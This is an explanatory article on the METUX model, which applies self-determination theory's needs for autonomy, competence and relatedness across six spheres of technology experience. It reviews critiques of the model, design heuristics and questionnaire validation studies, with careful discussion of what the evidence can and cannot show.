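# The METUX model: designing technology for motivation, engagement and wellbeing

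## The psychological theory that METUX applies to technology

METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) is a model for working out how a digital product affects its users' motivation and wellbeing. In their 2018 paper *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Richard Ryan presented it to researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for that use. Peters and Calvo had already written a book on technology and wellbeing. METUX is based on self-determination theory (SDT), a theory of motivation that Ryan, a psychologist, developed with Edward Deci.

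In the fifteen years before METUX, interaction designers had begun trying to make products enjoyable and engaging as well as usable, generally so that people would use them more. But usage doesn't reliably indicate benefit. Someone may open a game forty times a day because they enjoy it or because they can't stop, and the usage log would look the same. Peters and colleagues cite research on video games and media consumption in which heavy engagement crowded out healthier activities. None of the design frameworks they reviewed helped designers distinguish healthy from addictive engagement, and they wanted a model that would yield hypotheses for experiments. So they took three psychological needs from self-determination theory (SDT) and proposed asking whether a technology satisfies or frustrates them in each of six spheres, from the decision to adopt a product to its effect on society.

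### The three basic needs

Autonomy, in SDT, means acting willingly and in line with one's own goals and values. A phone supports it when the owner can decide which apps may interrupt, and frustrates it when apps keep demanding responses that the owner never agreed to give. Competence means feeling able and effective. A fitness tracker can support it with feedback that shows the wearer real progress; empty praise and meaningless numbers do nothing for it. Relatedness means feeling connected to others and having a sense of belonging, and a social feature does not guarantee it. Peters and colleagues cite an observational study of Facebook by Moira Burke and two co-authors. People who exchanged posts, comments and likes with particular friends reported less loneliness, while those who merely browsed other people's content reported more. (A study of that kind cannot tell whether browsing makes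 people lonely or lonely people browse.)

Autonomy causes the most confusion, because in ordinary speech it suggests independence, and in engineering it usually describes a machine that runs without supervision. In SDT, people are autonomous when they endorse what they are doing, even if they have willingly given up control or gladly depend on others. A driver who lets a navigation app pick every turn because she would rather think about something else is still autonomous. A clerk who must choose among twenty settings in a program he never wanted has plenty of control but little autonomy, so designers do not necessarily support autonomy by adding options.

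SDT researchers reserve the term "basic psychological need" for experiences that meet four conditions. The experience must be rewarding or motivating in itself. Satisfying the need must lead to flourishing, frustrating it must lead to negative experience, and both effects must hold across cultures and stages of life. Having a faster phone, for example, is not a basic psychological need, because many people flourish without one.

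A psychological need is frustrated when something actively thwarts it, not merely when it goes unsatisfied. Solitaire gives players no sense of belonging but leaves them no worse off, whereas being shut out of a group chat frustrates the need to belong. Psychologists therefore measure satisfaction and frustration separately.

### Controlled and autonomous motivation

In SDT, motivation differs in kind as well as in amount, and the kinds form a continuum from controlled to autonomous. An employee who installs an exercise app because her boss insists on it, and she wants to avoid a penalty, has the most controlled kind. Someone who installs it because he would feel guilty otherwise is slightly more autonomous, though he is still putting pressure on himself. Motivation is more autonomous in someone who wants the app because she values her health and thinks it will help her exercise, and more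 autonomous still in someone for whom exercise has become part of who he is. The most autonomous kind is intrinsic motivation, where people use the app simply because they enjoy it.

The woman who values her health may find the exercises dull. Her motivation is extrinsic, because she uses the app for the sake of her health, but it is also autonomous. Peters and colleagues report that autonomous extrinsic motivation has outcomes similar to those of intrinsic motivation. Download counts do not show the difference between her motivation and the employee's.

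Much of the evidence that control damages motivation comes from experiments on rewards. In *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies that measured people's reported interest in an activity or their free-choice behaviour, which is how much they continue the activity when free to do something else. Rewards for taking part, finishing and performing well reduced free-choice behaviour by 0.40, 0.36 and 0.28 standard deviations. Reported interest fell much less, by 0.15 with rewards for taking part and 0.17 with rewards for finishing. Positive feedback raised both measures. SDT researchers explain the difference by arguing that an expected payment feels controlling and so undermines people's need for autonomy, while praise for good work helps meet their need to feel competent.

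Other psychologists disputed the result. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded from their own 1994 meta-analysis that the negative effects were limited and easy to prevent in practice. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) published another meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. Both sides accepted that rewards can do some harm but disagreed about how common the harm is and how easily a teacher or manager can avoid it. It matters here that two of the three people defending the stronger conclusion founded SDT. All of these studies predate the smartphone, so applying them to an app's points, badges and streaks is an inference, though a reasonable one.

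### From a design feature to wellbeing

According to METUX, a design feature can increase motivation, engagement and wellbeing by giving users experiences that satisfy their psychological needs. For example, a fitness tracker's monthly summary might show a user that she now walks up a hill that she couldn't climb in spring. This satisfies her need for competence, which raises her motivation to exercise, her engagement with the tracker and, if the effect is large enough, her wellbeing.

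Statisticians call a variable in the middle of such a chain a mediator. To establish that need satisfaction is a mediator, a researcher has to show that the feature changes it, that it correlates with the outcome, and that the feature's effect on the outcome shrinks or disappears after controlling for need satisfaction.

Need satisfaction is useful to designers because a product affects it more directly than it affects wellbeing, which changes slowly and has many causes. A team can't wait a year to learn whether a new summary screen improved anybody's life. If need satisfaction does lead to motivation and wellbeing, the team can try two versions, ask users how capable or how pressured each made them feel, and keep the better one, expecting motivation and wellbeing to improve as a result.

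Most of the evidence Peters and colleagues cite for the later links comes from outside technology. In a meta-analysis of 184 health studies, care that supported patients' autonomy predicted need satisfaction, and need satisfaction together with autonomous motivation predicted better health. They also cite other meta-analyses on exercise, sport and physical education, and a review of workplace research. Prediction does not prove causation, and a clinic differs from an app in many ways. Still, the pattern recurs in very different settings, which gives some reason to expect it in software too.

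If satisfying needs makes people engage, then a product that satisfies them very well may be one that people cannot stop using. The SDT researchers' website describes such a case on its page *Technology*. A game or social media app satisfies autonomy and competence moment by moment, but use becomes compulsive, work and relationships suffer, and the user feels less and less in control. Yet Peters and colleagues call the three needs "always safe targets for design", because nobody can feel too willing, too capable or too connected to others. The two positions are consistent only if the second concerns a person's life as a whole, since a player can get so much competence from one game that the game displaces everything else. METUX uses separate spheres because it would otherwise give such a game the highest rating despite this harm.

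### Three needs or thirteen

In their earlier book *Positive Computing* (2014), Calvo and Peters asked designers of every kind of technology to aim at known determinants of wellbeing, including self-awareness, compassion, gratitude and motivation, and to use psychologists' measures of each. Marc Hassenzahl, a researcher in experience design, started from needs, which included popularity and stimulation as well as autonomy. He proposed finding "experience patterns", the essence of activities that already fulfil a need, and building products around them. Peters and colleagues found both approaches hard to apply because nobody had yet identified clear design features for the determinants or compiled a library of tested patterns. METUX combines the broad aim of *Positive Computing* with Hassenzahl's focus on needs, but reduces the needs to three.

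*The METUX model* limits its list of basic psychological needs to autonomy, competence and relatedness, partly because it treats other candidates as products of these three. In the paper's account, people sometimes want popularity, but they get it through relatedness and competence. Compassion comes largely from relatedness, while autonomy and competence distinguish it from mere distress at another person's pain. Both ideas may still inspire designers, but the paper recommends that teams measure the three needs that produce them. It excludes stimulation because people can have too much of it. It also cites four decades of evidence that the three needs predict motivation and wellbeing.

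In *Beyond Maslow's Pyramid*, Desmet and Fokkinga (2020) took their definition of a need from Deci and Ryan and identified thirteen: autonomy, beauty, comfort, community, competence, fitness, impact, morality, purpose, recognition, relatedness, security and stimulation. They used five criteria from the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary, under which a fundamental need applies to all people, does not derive from another need, leads to wellbeing when fulfilled and pathology when unfulfilled, motivates people in a wide variety of situations, and affects many kinds of behaviour. Using these criteria, they read six existing lists of needs, grouped the entries, and argued over the differences until they agreed.

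These criteria overlap heavily with the four conditions in SDT, so the two sides largely agree on what a basic need is. Both also agree that popularity is not a basic need. Desmet and Fokkinga classify it as a sub-need of recognition, alongside respect and status, and accept that sub-needs derive from something more basic. The two sides disagree about whether recognition, beauty or security can be reduced to SDT's original three needs.

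Their main reason for a longer list is that it is more useful to designers. They compare designers to waiters, who have to tell wine glasses from espresso cups, whereas a recycling plant only has to tell glass from ceramic. One of their examples is high-heeled shoes, which many people find elegant but which are impractical and hurt to wear. A list of thirteen needs lets a designer weigh the gain in beauty against the losses in comfort and competence, while a list of three has an obvious place only for the loss of competence.

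The longer list has less support as an account of human nature. Desmet and Fokkinga present it as a typology, which describes but does not explain causes. Three of the six lists they drew on are lists of goals or values, and people can value something without being harmed by its absence. They also cite Louis Tay and Ed Diener's study of more than sixty thousand people in 123 countries, which found that several needs contributed independently to wellbeing. But that study tested Abraham Maslow's older theory of needs, nine years before the longer list was drawn up. Settling the question would take evidence that a need such as recognition still predicts wellbeing among people who are equally satisfied in autonomy, competence and relatedness.

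Two groups have turned the thirteen needs into questionnaires. In *UNeedS*, Wolf, Maas and colleagues (2022) argued that HCI had no consensus on which needs to study and that its usual instruments neglected frustration. They wrote 26 four-item scales in German, one for the satisfaction and one for the frustration of each need. In early data, 230 people each described an experience with technology worth telling and then rated it. The satisfaction scales were fairly consistent internally. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers within a scale agree and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.69 for comfort to 0.90 for competence. Only 8 percent of the experiences were negative, and the team did not yet have enough data to report on the frustration scales. It also lacked the data for a full factor analysis, which tests whether answers fall into the clusters that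 a theory predicts, and left open whether the thirteen needs would show up in data at all.

In *Introducing the Fundamental User Needs (FUN) Scales*, Huang, Desmet and Mugge (2025) argue that questionnaires built on METUX risk oversimplifying human experience and give designers too little detail because they cover only three needs. They developed and tested scales for thirteen needs instead. They sorted 665 items from 31 earlier questionnaires by need, wrote 780 new ones, asked nine experts to rate a shortlist, and ran factor analyses on answers from 502 people. The final scales have 39 items for satisfaction and 39 for frustration. Of the older items, 159 concerned autonomy and only nine concerned purpose. Psychologists have therefore measured the thirteen needs very unevenly, which gives some support to those who defend the shorter list.

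Factor analysis can show that people distinguish between kinds of experience when they rate a product, but not whether they languish without each one. The FUN study provides little evidence on this second question because Huang and colleagues checked their scores against users' satisfaction with the product, not against wellbeing.

The three needs have also been hard to measure separately. Huang and colleagues note that Hassenzahl and two co-authors dropped every item on autonomy when adapting an earlier questionnaire to interactive products, because the answers overlapped with those for other needs. Autonomy may be the most studied of the three needs in technology research, but it may still be hard to distinguish from the others in a person's experience of using a phone.

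## The six spheres of technology experience and their use in design

Designers can mean different things when they say a product supports autonomy. A settings menu that lets people customise their software affects how autonomous they feel while using it, whereas a self-driving car that lets a blind person travel alone changes what that person can do in daily life. To address this ambiguity, Rafael Calvo, Dorian Peters and two co-authors distinguished four spheres of autonomy in a 2014 workshop paper for CHI, the main HCI conference.

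In the METUX paper, Peters and colleagues extended the idea from autonomy to all three needs. They described four spheres of use (interface, task, behaviour and life) and added adoption, which comes before use, and society, which includes people who never use the product. HCI researchers had often studied only the interface, and some had argued that anything beyond it lay outside their field.

### What each sphere covers

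| Sphere | Question for the designer | Outcome to expect if the answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | How willingly do people take up the product, and how competent do they expect to be with it? | Purchase or download |
| Interface | Does handling the controls and screens satisfy users' needs? | Engagement with the technology, usability, user satisfaction |
| Task | Do the specific things the technology lets people do satisfy their needs? | Engagement with the task, user satisfaction |
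| Behaviour | Does the technology improve need satisfaction in the wider activity it supports? | Engagement and satisfaction with the activity, wellbeing during it, results such as weight loss |
| Life | Does the technology change need satisfaction in the user's life overall? | Life satisfaction and flourishing |
| Society | How does the technology affect everyone's wellbeing, including that of non-users? | Higher wellbeing across the population |

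For a fitness tracker, the adoption sphere runs from when a woman first hears of the device to when she first uses it. Peters and colleagues predict that she is more likely to buy it if she wants it for her own reasons and expects to manage it easily. Older research on adoption emphasised perceived usefulness, the belief that a system will improve one's performance at work. Perceived usefulness can't explain why an employee installs a video-calling app that he considers useless but his employer requires. METUX covers this case because designers who use it ask how freely people adopt a product as well as what they hope to gain.

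Once the woman starts wearing her tracker, she enters the interface sphere, which covers its controls, menus, display and appearance. If she cannot find last week's figures, the tracker frustrates her needs for competence and autonomy. The task sphere covers what she can do with it, such as counting steps, monitoring her heart rate and timing her sessions. She may find the display easy to read but step counting pointless. The behaviour sphere covers exercise itself, which she could do without a tracker. Peters and colleagues point out that people can enjoy an exercise app without becoming more willing to exercise.

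A user who exercises more may feel better in general, which is an effect in the life sphere. Many good products will have no measurable effect in that sphere. For example, a well-designed egg timer can make someone a more confident cook without changing their satisfaction with life.

In the society sphere, the hope is that enough people will exercise more for the health of the whole population to improve. Technology can also harm people who don't use it. Self-driving cars may improve their passengers' lives while taking work from taxi, bus and truck drivers.

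A product doesn't have to satisfy every need in every sphere. For example, a grandfather may download a video-calling app because he hopes to talk to his grandchildren. Peters and colleagues count this hope as an autonomous reason for adopting the app, not as relatedness, because he hasn't spoken to them yet. Not every interface needs social features, either. A share button in a mindfulness app may lead users to compare themselves with others, which defeats the purpose of the practice. Leaving the button out may do more for users' relationships, but designers could detect that benefit only by looking beyond the interface.

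### When spheres conflict

The main reason for separating the spheres is that a product can satisfy a need in one and frustrate the same need in another. For example, someone may become expert with her calendar software but feel less in control of her time after seeing all her appointments in colour on a single screen, even though the calendar would do well in a usability test.

The conflict can also run the other way, when a clumsy product benefits its users. In *Satisfied or Frustrated?*, Wannheden, Stenfors and colleagues (2021) studied Swedish primary care patients, most of whom had high blood pressure. The patients received an activity bracelet, and many also received a blood pressure cuff. An app shared their readings with clinic staff. Seven months after recruitment ended, 121 patients answered open questions about the experience, and the researchers sorted the answers by need and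 sphere.

The researchers found only frustration in the interface sphere. Devices failed to sync, step counts looked wrong, and patients could not turn off some notifications. Yet many patients said they now understood their health better, an improvement the researchers placed mainly in the behaviour sphere. One patient's blood pressure was almost always high at the clinic. Home readings showed it was usually rather low, and the patient was able to take less medication.

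Autonomy suffered differently in each sphere, so better notification settings would remove only one of the problems. Some patients also felt pressure from staff to take readings more often (task) or guilt when they did not exercise (behaviour), and one felt marked by a psychiatric diagnosis after a short period of exhaustion (life).

The results fit METUX, but the method probably exaggerated the contrast. One of the seven questions was directly about challenges, and people seldom mention a menu that works. Wannheden and colleagues also pooled their themes across patients, so the people who struggled with syncing may not be the ones who learned most about their health. To find a conflict between spheres in one person's experience, researchers have to ask that person about several spheres, which the METUX questionnaires allow.

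### Can a person have too much of a need?

Peters and colleagues use the spheres to explain addiction to a game that displaces everything else. In the life sphere, the player loses relatedness because she neglects her friends, and she loses autonomy because she feels less able to make decisions that reflect her values.

Yet they say that nobody can "overfill" on a basic need. A player may find a game too easy, but she doesn't wish she were less competent at it. Someone worn out by parties has had too much unwanted company, which is different from feeling too close to people. If that is right, something other than too much need satisfaction must be harming the addicted player.

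Lost time is the most likely cause of the damage to her friendships. If ten minutes of play a day gave her the same sense of mastery, she would be just as satisfied and her friendships would survive. Six hours a day would harm them even if she had stopped enjoying the game. One of the questionnaire items that Peters and colleagues wrote for the life sphere fits this explanation: "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should."

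The claim about overfilling can hold for how people feel, but that doesn't make the three needs always safe targets for design, because satisfaction also keeps the player playing. A team that makes each session more satisfying may unintentionally increase the hours of play. The needs are safe targets only if the team also checks the effects in the life sphere. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that anyone who claims a technology does no harm to wellbeing will need to measure it at that level.

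A lonely teenager who plays a game for three hours may not be giving up anything he would otherwise have had. A single survey can't show whether the game displaced other parts of a player's life or filled a gap that was already there. Researchers would have to follow players for months to find out.

### Are these the right divisions?

Peters and colleagues describe the boundaries between the six spheres as conceptual, accept that the spheres overlap, and allow that other divisions may prove more useful. They expect society to be by far the hardest sphere to assess, because a technology's effects on a whole society interact and researchers will need new methods to measure them. Calvo, Peters and colleagues took a firmer position in *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* (2020), a chapter that uses YouTube as its case, arguing that anyone analysing support for autonomy must consider at least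 six spheres to capture contradictory and downstream effects.

In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 161 papers and noted that the METUX team had not made clear why it divided experience into spheres. They sorted the papers by several other aspects of autonomy, including time-scale: interactions of a few seconds, episodes of up to a few hours, and life over days or longer.

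Time-scales are easier to apply than spheres, because measuring the time resolves most disagreements, while assigning an experience to a sphere takes judgement. Wannheden and colleagues had trouble classifying blood pressure readings. Taking one with the cuff and the app could count as a task, but it could equally count as part of the behaviour of looking after oneself, since people with high blood pressure take readings with or without an app. However, time-scales do not distinguish an hour of exercise from an hour spent trying to make the tracker sync, a difference that matters a good deal to a designer.

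### From the spheres to design decisions

A team can use the spheres to locate a problem, but it still has to decide what to build. Peters, in *Wellbeing supportive design* (2021), acknowledges that METUX does not include specific design guidelines, and offers 14 heuristics and 28 strategies to fill the gap. The heuristics are rules of thumb, like those usability specialists have used for decades, and the strategies are examples of how to apply them. She took them mainly from Ryan and Deci's 2017 handbook on SDT, and also from existing guidelines for coaching, behaviour change and crisis communication, keeping only those that transfer easily to technology. Nine heuristics concern autonomy, three competence and two relatedness.

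One of the autonomy heuristics is to provide a meaningful rationale. For example, a web form can include a link beside a question to an explanation of why the company wants the information. Wary users can read it and decide whether they agree with the request, while others can ignore it. Users have no more control over the form, but they can endorse what they are doing.

Peters also advises designers to communicate without controlling people. Her example is EQClinic, a program that trains medical students to talk to patients. After an interview, a student might learn that he talked for about 70 percent of it. The designers deliberately left out any comment that this was too much, because the student and his teacher know the context and can judge better than the software.

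Small differences in wording can affect relatedness. Users of a knitting site may feel some sense of company when it shows how many other knitters are online, but shoppers may well feel manipulated when a shop uses almost the same feature to show how many other customers are viewing the same item.

The guidelines also help teams interpret user feedback. If users call a product nagging, intrusive or manipulative, Peters would suspect that it frustrates their autonomy. "Clumsy" and "overwhelming" suggest a problem with competence, and "alienating" suggests a problem with relatedness.

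Sometimes a design team has to accept one frustration to prevent a worse one. An extra consent screen is a nuisance in the interface sphere, but without it people may give away data they would have preferred to keep. Peters recommends using the spheres to set out such trade-offs, but says there are no easy answers. The model has no formula for weighing a small annoyance to everyone against a serious harm to a few, so the team has to negotiate, preferably with a range of the people affected.

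Peters acknowledges that her heuristics come mostly from research in other fields, such as education and sport, and she expects testing in practice to change them. Usability heuristics, by contrast, came mostly from hundreds of user tests, and designers have had decades to try them out. Peters also warns that some of her heuristics, including the advice to protect users' attention, will not suit every business model.

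Designers had already raised that last problem. For *Tools for Wellbeing-Supportive Design*, Peters, Ahmadpour and Calvo (2020) interviewed 15 designers from four countries. All 15 believed that colleagues would be interested in tools for wellbeing, but eight worried about conflicts between their own values and those of their organisations, particularly about persuading clients and managers to pay for the extra work. One had been told "that's not our problem". Designers in that position may need evidence that wellbeing is good for business more than they need another heuristic.

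The researchers then made a deck of cards about the needs and spheres, and designed a two-and-a-half-hour workshop in which groups analysed one technology and redesigned another using METUX. They tried out both at CHI in 2019. Of the 42 people who attended, 34 completed a questionnaire rating how useful, enjoyable and difficult the materials were. Half of these respondents were students, and only nine were practising designers. Such ratings can show whether people liked a workshop, but not whether they later designed anything differently.

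The materials have since grown into Positive Computing's *Wellbeing Supportive Design Toolkit*, which is free and now contains 15 heuristics and 30 strategies. It includes a two-hour workshop that teams can run without a facilitator, the METUX questionnaires, and a sheet of questions for judging a design or generating ideas. Positive Computing also provides a reference sheet on the spheres, which colleagues discussing support for autonomy can use to check that they mean the same kind of support.

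According to the website, more than 100 designers and researchers have tested the toolkit, and feedback from more than 60 professionals helped refine the workshop. To learn whether the toolkit leads to better products, someone would have to give the same brief to teams with and without it, then compare how well their products satisfy users' needs.

### How much of the model researchers use

HCI researchers use the three needs much more than the six spheres. Alberts, Lyngs and Lukoff (2024), in *Designing for Sustained Motivation*, reviewed 15 papers that apply SDT to technologies that help people change their own behaviour, such as fitness apps and robots that help children learn words in a second language. Thirteen used the basic needs. Ten aimed mainly to make the technology enjoyable, on the theory that people who like using it will keep up the behaviour. Only one explicitly mentioned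 helping people maintain good habits outside the technology. In METUX terms, most of these researchers designed for the interface and task spheres and hoped that this would also bring benefits in the behaviour sphere.

Alberts and colleagues consider this risky. Companies discontinue apps or start charging for them, and users get bored. Someone who exercised mainly because the app was fun may then stop exercising. Even while the app is still fun, it can encourage the wrong behavior, as when a runner damages her health to preserve a streak.

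Researchers' testing methods also limited what they could find. Nine of the 15 papers tested a new design, and in four of those trials people used it only once. A single session can't show whether a design changes people's exercise habits, let alone their lives as a whole. Only four papers used a complete, validated SDT scale, and only one of those scales came from METUX. Some researchers assumed that a feature supported a need because the two sounded related. One team, for example, suggested that a robot's mere presence could support relatedness.

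Fifteen papers is a small sample, and Alberts and colleagues included only papers from one digital library that mentioned SDT in their abstracts. But Bennett and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger review. Of their 161 papers, 72 dealt only with episodes shorter than a day, 35 dealt only with longer stretches of life, and few addressed autonomy at more than one time-scale. Many of those papers predate METUX, so researchers were already studying one level at a time before the model existed, and not only in work on SDT.

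Researchers who use METUX tend to use only part of it. *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* concentrates on the interface and task spheres. Wannheden and colleagues covered four spheres, but they surveyed patients who had already adopted the technology, and the few remarks they collected about society were too vague to connect with any need. *Navigating the Serious Game Design Landscape* (2024) summarizes all six for game designers but does not test the model. Work based on the three needs also continues. *Social, Spatial, and Self-Presence as Predictors of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction* (2026), for example, is a study of whether the feeling of being present in social virtual reality predicts how well it satisfies each need.

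Practical constraints explain some of this selectiveness. A team with one app and a few months can ask its users about the interface and the task. To assess the app's effect on society, the team would need to survey the wider population and separate that effect from other changes over the same period.

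## What experiments and questionnaires show

Researchers measured the three needs in technology users before METUX existed. Two of their studies, one of an exercise game and one of a fitness tracker, test the psychological theory behind the model but not its six spheres. The two studies also differ greatly in how well they can show cause and effect.

### Needs without the spheres

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Need Satisfaction Supportive Game Features as Motivational Determinants*, ran an experiment with a game they had built. Players ran on the spot on a dance mat to move a character through ancient Greece. One set of features supported autonomy by letting players customise the character and choose which of its abilities to improve and what it said in conversations. Another set supported competence by adjusting the difficulty to the player's performance, displaying a "heroism" score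 and awarding badges. The researchers randomly assigned 160 students, none of whom exercised much, to play a version with both sets, one set or neither for 15 minutes.

Players with the autonomy features rated their autonomy at 3.64 out of 7, against 3.20 for players without them. The competence features raised competence ratings from 4.42 to 4.79. Each set also increased enjoyment, the wish to play again and the overall rating of the game, but not the effort players said they put in. The effects were small: each set explained between 3 and 8 percent of the variation in the ratings it changed. Because players were randomly assigned to a version, the features are the best explanation for the differences.

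The evidence that need satisfaction caused the enjoyment is weaker. The researchers measured how autonomous players felt rather than manipulating it. They asked after the game, in the same questionnaire as enjoyment, so players who had fun may have remembered more freedom. When Peng and colleagues controlled for autonomy satisfaction, the effect of the autonomy features on enjoyment fell from 0.20 to 0.10 standardised units and was no longer statistically significant. They call this full mediation, although half of the estimated effect remained. Some of their autonomy items also nearly describe the features. A player could agree with "I had many opportunities to choose how to grow my character" without caring about the character.

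With the competence features on, the difficulty went down about once per player and hardly ever went up, according to the game's logs. Most players therefore got an easier game, although Peters and colleagues describe these features as a system for creating optimal challenges. The same players also saw their scores and earned badges, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of features within a set, so their experiment doesn't settle whether badges help or harm.

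Kerner and Goodyear (2017), in *The motivational impact of wearable healthy lifestyle technologies*, gave Fitbit activity trackers to pupils aged 13 and 14 at two British schools for eight weeks, and compared questionnaires that 84 of them completed before and after. Satisfaction of all three needs in physical activity fell, although the researchers had expected it to rise. On six-point scales, autonomy dropped by 0.40, relatedness by 0.27 and competence by 0.17. The pupils' autonomous motivation to be active also fell.

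In focus groups, pupils complained about the tracker's preset target of 10,000 steps, which some felt unable to reach. They also described competing with friends, and one used to walk up and down a corridor before bed so that nobody else would win. Others got bored after four or five weeks, which a fifteen-minute session with a game would not reveal.

These accounts believably explain the drop in competence, but they explain less about autonomy, which fell furthest and which the pupils hardly discussed. A bigger problem is that every pupil wore a tracker. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether the tracker lowered the scores or something else did, such as exams, the weather or a different sport in PE lessons. Kerner and Goodyear write that the Fitbit had negative effects on motivation, but their design cannot establish this. They also lacked reliable step counts, so they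 could not say whether the pupils became less active.

### How the METUX questionnaires work

The METUX team wrote its own questionnaires so that researchers could ask about each sphere separately. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Autonomy and Competence in Technology Adoption Questionnaire (ACTA)* lists twelve reasons for starting to use a technology, and people rate how true each one is for them. Six reasons are controlled, including "I feel pressured to use it" and "It will look good to others if I use it," and six are autonomous, including "It is going to be fun to use." Two more items measure whether people expect to use the technology effectively and find it easy.

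To score the reasons, researchers average the six autonomous answers and the six controlled answers separately. Some then subtract the second average from the first to get a single index. Suppose an employee likes a new scheduling app and her manager also insists on it. On a scale from 1 to 7, she might average 6 on both sets of reasons, while a colleague who barely cares might average 2 on both (these scores are invented). Both would have an index of zero despite their very different motives, so it's better to keep the two averages.

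The TENS scales (Technology-based Experience of Need Satisfaction) cover the time after adoption. Peters and colleagues adapted the interface and task scales from a questionnaire for video games. An interface item might ask whether a product offers useful options, and a task item whether the user feels confident doing a particular thing with it. One life item asks whether the technology has given the user a greater sense of belonging to a community. Researchers insert the name of the product or task, so they can use much the same questions for a fitness band and a word processor. The 2018 set had no behaviour scale, so Peters and colleagues recommended existing questionnaires about activities such as exercise, or adaptations of more general ones.

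### The 2018 pilot

The team tested its questionnaires on 400 people, 100 for each of four technologies: Facebook, Google Docs, a music streaming service and a fitness band. Answers within each subscale were reasonably consistent, with Cronbach's alphas from 0.66 to 0.88.

Whether people distinguish between the spheres was more important for METUX. Competence at the interface correlated at 0.74 with competence in the task and at 0.56 with competence in life. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's account of the pilot describes needs in the different spheres as highly related yet distinct.

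Competence at the interface and competence at the task correlated at 0.74, but random error in questionnaires makes correlations look weaker than they are. Both competence scales had an alpha of 0.79, and the standard correction for error at that level raises the correlation to about 0.94. On this rough estimate, people barely distinguished between feeling capable with the controls and feeling capable at the task. The autonomy scales were more distinct. However, autonomy at the interface correlated more strongly with autonomy in life (0.61) than with autonomy in the task (0.52), although the model places the task between the interface and life.

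The pilot also gave early signs that different needs matter for different products. For instance, relatedness in life predicted how satisfied people were with Facebook but not with Google Docs. Peters and colleagues presented the questionnaires as first versions that needed more thorough validation.

### A test with students

Three University of Bergen researchers who were not among METUX's authors used the 2018 scales in *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education*. They asked 426 students, some on Norwegian campuses and some recruited online, to choose a digital tool they used for learning and rate their autonomy and competence in the interface and task spheres. The researchers left out relatedness because they could not know whether such varied tools offered any contact with other people. For the behaviour and life spheres, they measured outcomes instead of needs, asking students how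 much they learned with the tool and how well their lives were going.

Three of the four need scales fitted the data badly at first, largely because of negatively worded items. The researchers dropped two items from the interface autonomy scale and allowed for extra overlap between pairs of items in the two competence scales. Fit improved, but it was bound to, because they adjusted the scales using the same answers they were testing them on. The fourth scale, for autonomy in the task, still had an RMSEA (a measure of misfit) of 0.21, above the researchers' own limit of 0.10 for an acceptable scale.

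As METUX predicts, students who felt more autonomous and competent with the interface also tended to feel that way in the task. The link was strongest for competence, where interface and task ratings shared about two thirds of their variance. Competence in the task predicted higher perceived usability and wellbeing but, unexpectedly, less absorbed attention. The researchers suggest that immersion in a tool may do little to help learners, or may even hinder them.

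The paper is inconsistent about autonomy in the task. The results text links it to a tool's visual appeal but not to usability, while the discussion and the table of indirect effects report the reverse. The link to usability has more support, because the abstract also mentions it and leaves out appeal. All four parts report that students with more autonomy in the task found the tool more rewarding.

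Neither task competence nor task autonomy predicted perceived learning in the full model, even though on their own they correlated with it at 0.41 and 0.25. When predictors overlap this much, their separate effects are hard to estimate, so the result is weak evidence that needs don't matter for learning, but the prediction still failed. The four need scores correlated with wellbeing at only 0.14 to 0.21, so each could account for 2 to 4 percent of the differences in wellbeing between students, and the researchers had expected little more.

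### The revised scales and four products

In 2023 Peters, Calvo and Ryan, with a fourth researcher, published the larger validation they had planned. They wrote separate items for satisfaction and frustration, which the first versions had combined, and included a scale for the behaviour sphere. They removed relatedness from the interface scale, reasoning that buttons and menus do not normally make people feel connected to others.

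The team first tested long versions of the METUX scales on 353 people who used either Facebook or a university learning platform. They then recruited 1,221 users of Facebook, TikTok, or the learning platforms Blackboard and Moodle, about 300 for each, and cut every subscale to three items. In both samples the answers mostly formed the clusters the theory predicts, although the short interface scale fitted less well than the others. Academics can use the revised versions from the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *METUX Scales* page, but commercial users need permission.

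Scoring each sphere separately lets researchers look for people whose experience differs between spheres. For example, a TikTok user might give 6, 6 and 5 out of 7 on the items for autonomy satisfaction at the interface, and 5, 6 and 4 on those for autonomy frustration in life. Her averages of 5.7 and 5.0 are both above the midpoint of 4, so she counts as satisfied at the interface but frustrated in life. The team counted the real users who fitted this description, and used regression to find which sphere best predicted overall satisfaction with each product.

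| Product | Sphere in which need satisfaction best predicted overall satisfaction | Autonomy satisfied at the interface but frustrated in life | Competence satisfied at the interface but frustrated in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Behaviour | 5% | 10% |
| TikTok | Behaviour | 9% | 7% |
| Blackboard | Interface | 5% | 3% |
| Moodle | Interface | 3% | 4% |

The users in the last two columns are the most direct evidence for what METUX adds to SDT, because a questionnaire about the interface alone would have counted them as satisfied. But there are few of them. Nine percent of the TikTok group is fewer than 30 people, and some may be included only because they answered carelessly or scored just above the midpoint. The team also had not planned this analysis in advance. Repeating it with a new sample would show whether the percentages are similar.

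For the two social apps, the behaviour studied was keeping up with friends and family, so it makes sense that people judge Facebook by how well it helps them do that. Students usually have to use whichever learning platform their university has bought, and may notice it mainly when it is awkward. The two apps also differed in the kind of frustration that was linked to lower satisfaction. TikTok users were less satisfied with the app if it frustrated their needs in life, while Facebook users were less satisfied if it frustrated them in particular tasks.

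In the regressions, people whose needs the social apps frustrated more in the behaviour sphere were more satisfied with the apps, which makes no obvious sense. The simple correlations were negative, at about -0.28, and the team suspects that overlap between the scales produced the reversal. If so, the ranking of spheres in the table also deserves some caution, since it comes from the same regressions.

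Competence at the interface correlated at 0.76 with the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire that designers have used since the 1990s. For competence in the other spheres, the correlations were under 0.6. This is good evidence that the interface scale measures what it should. It also suggests that a company that already tests usability would learn less from the interface scale than from the other three.

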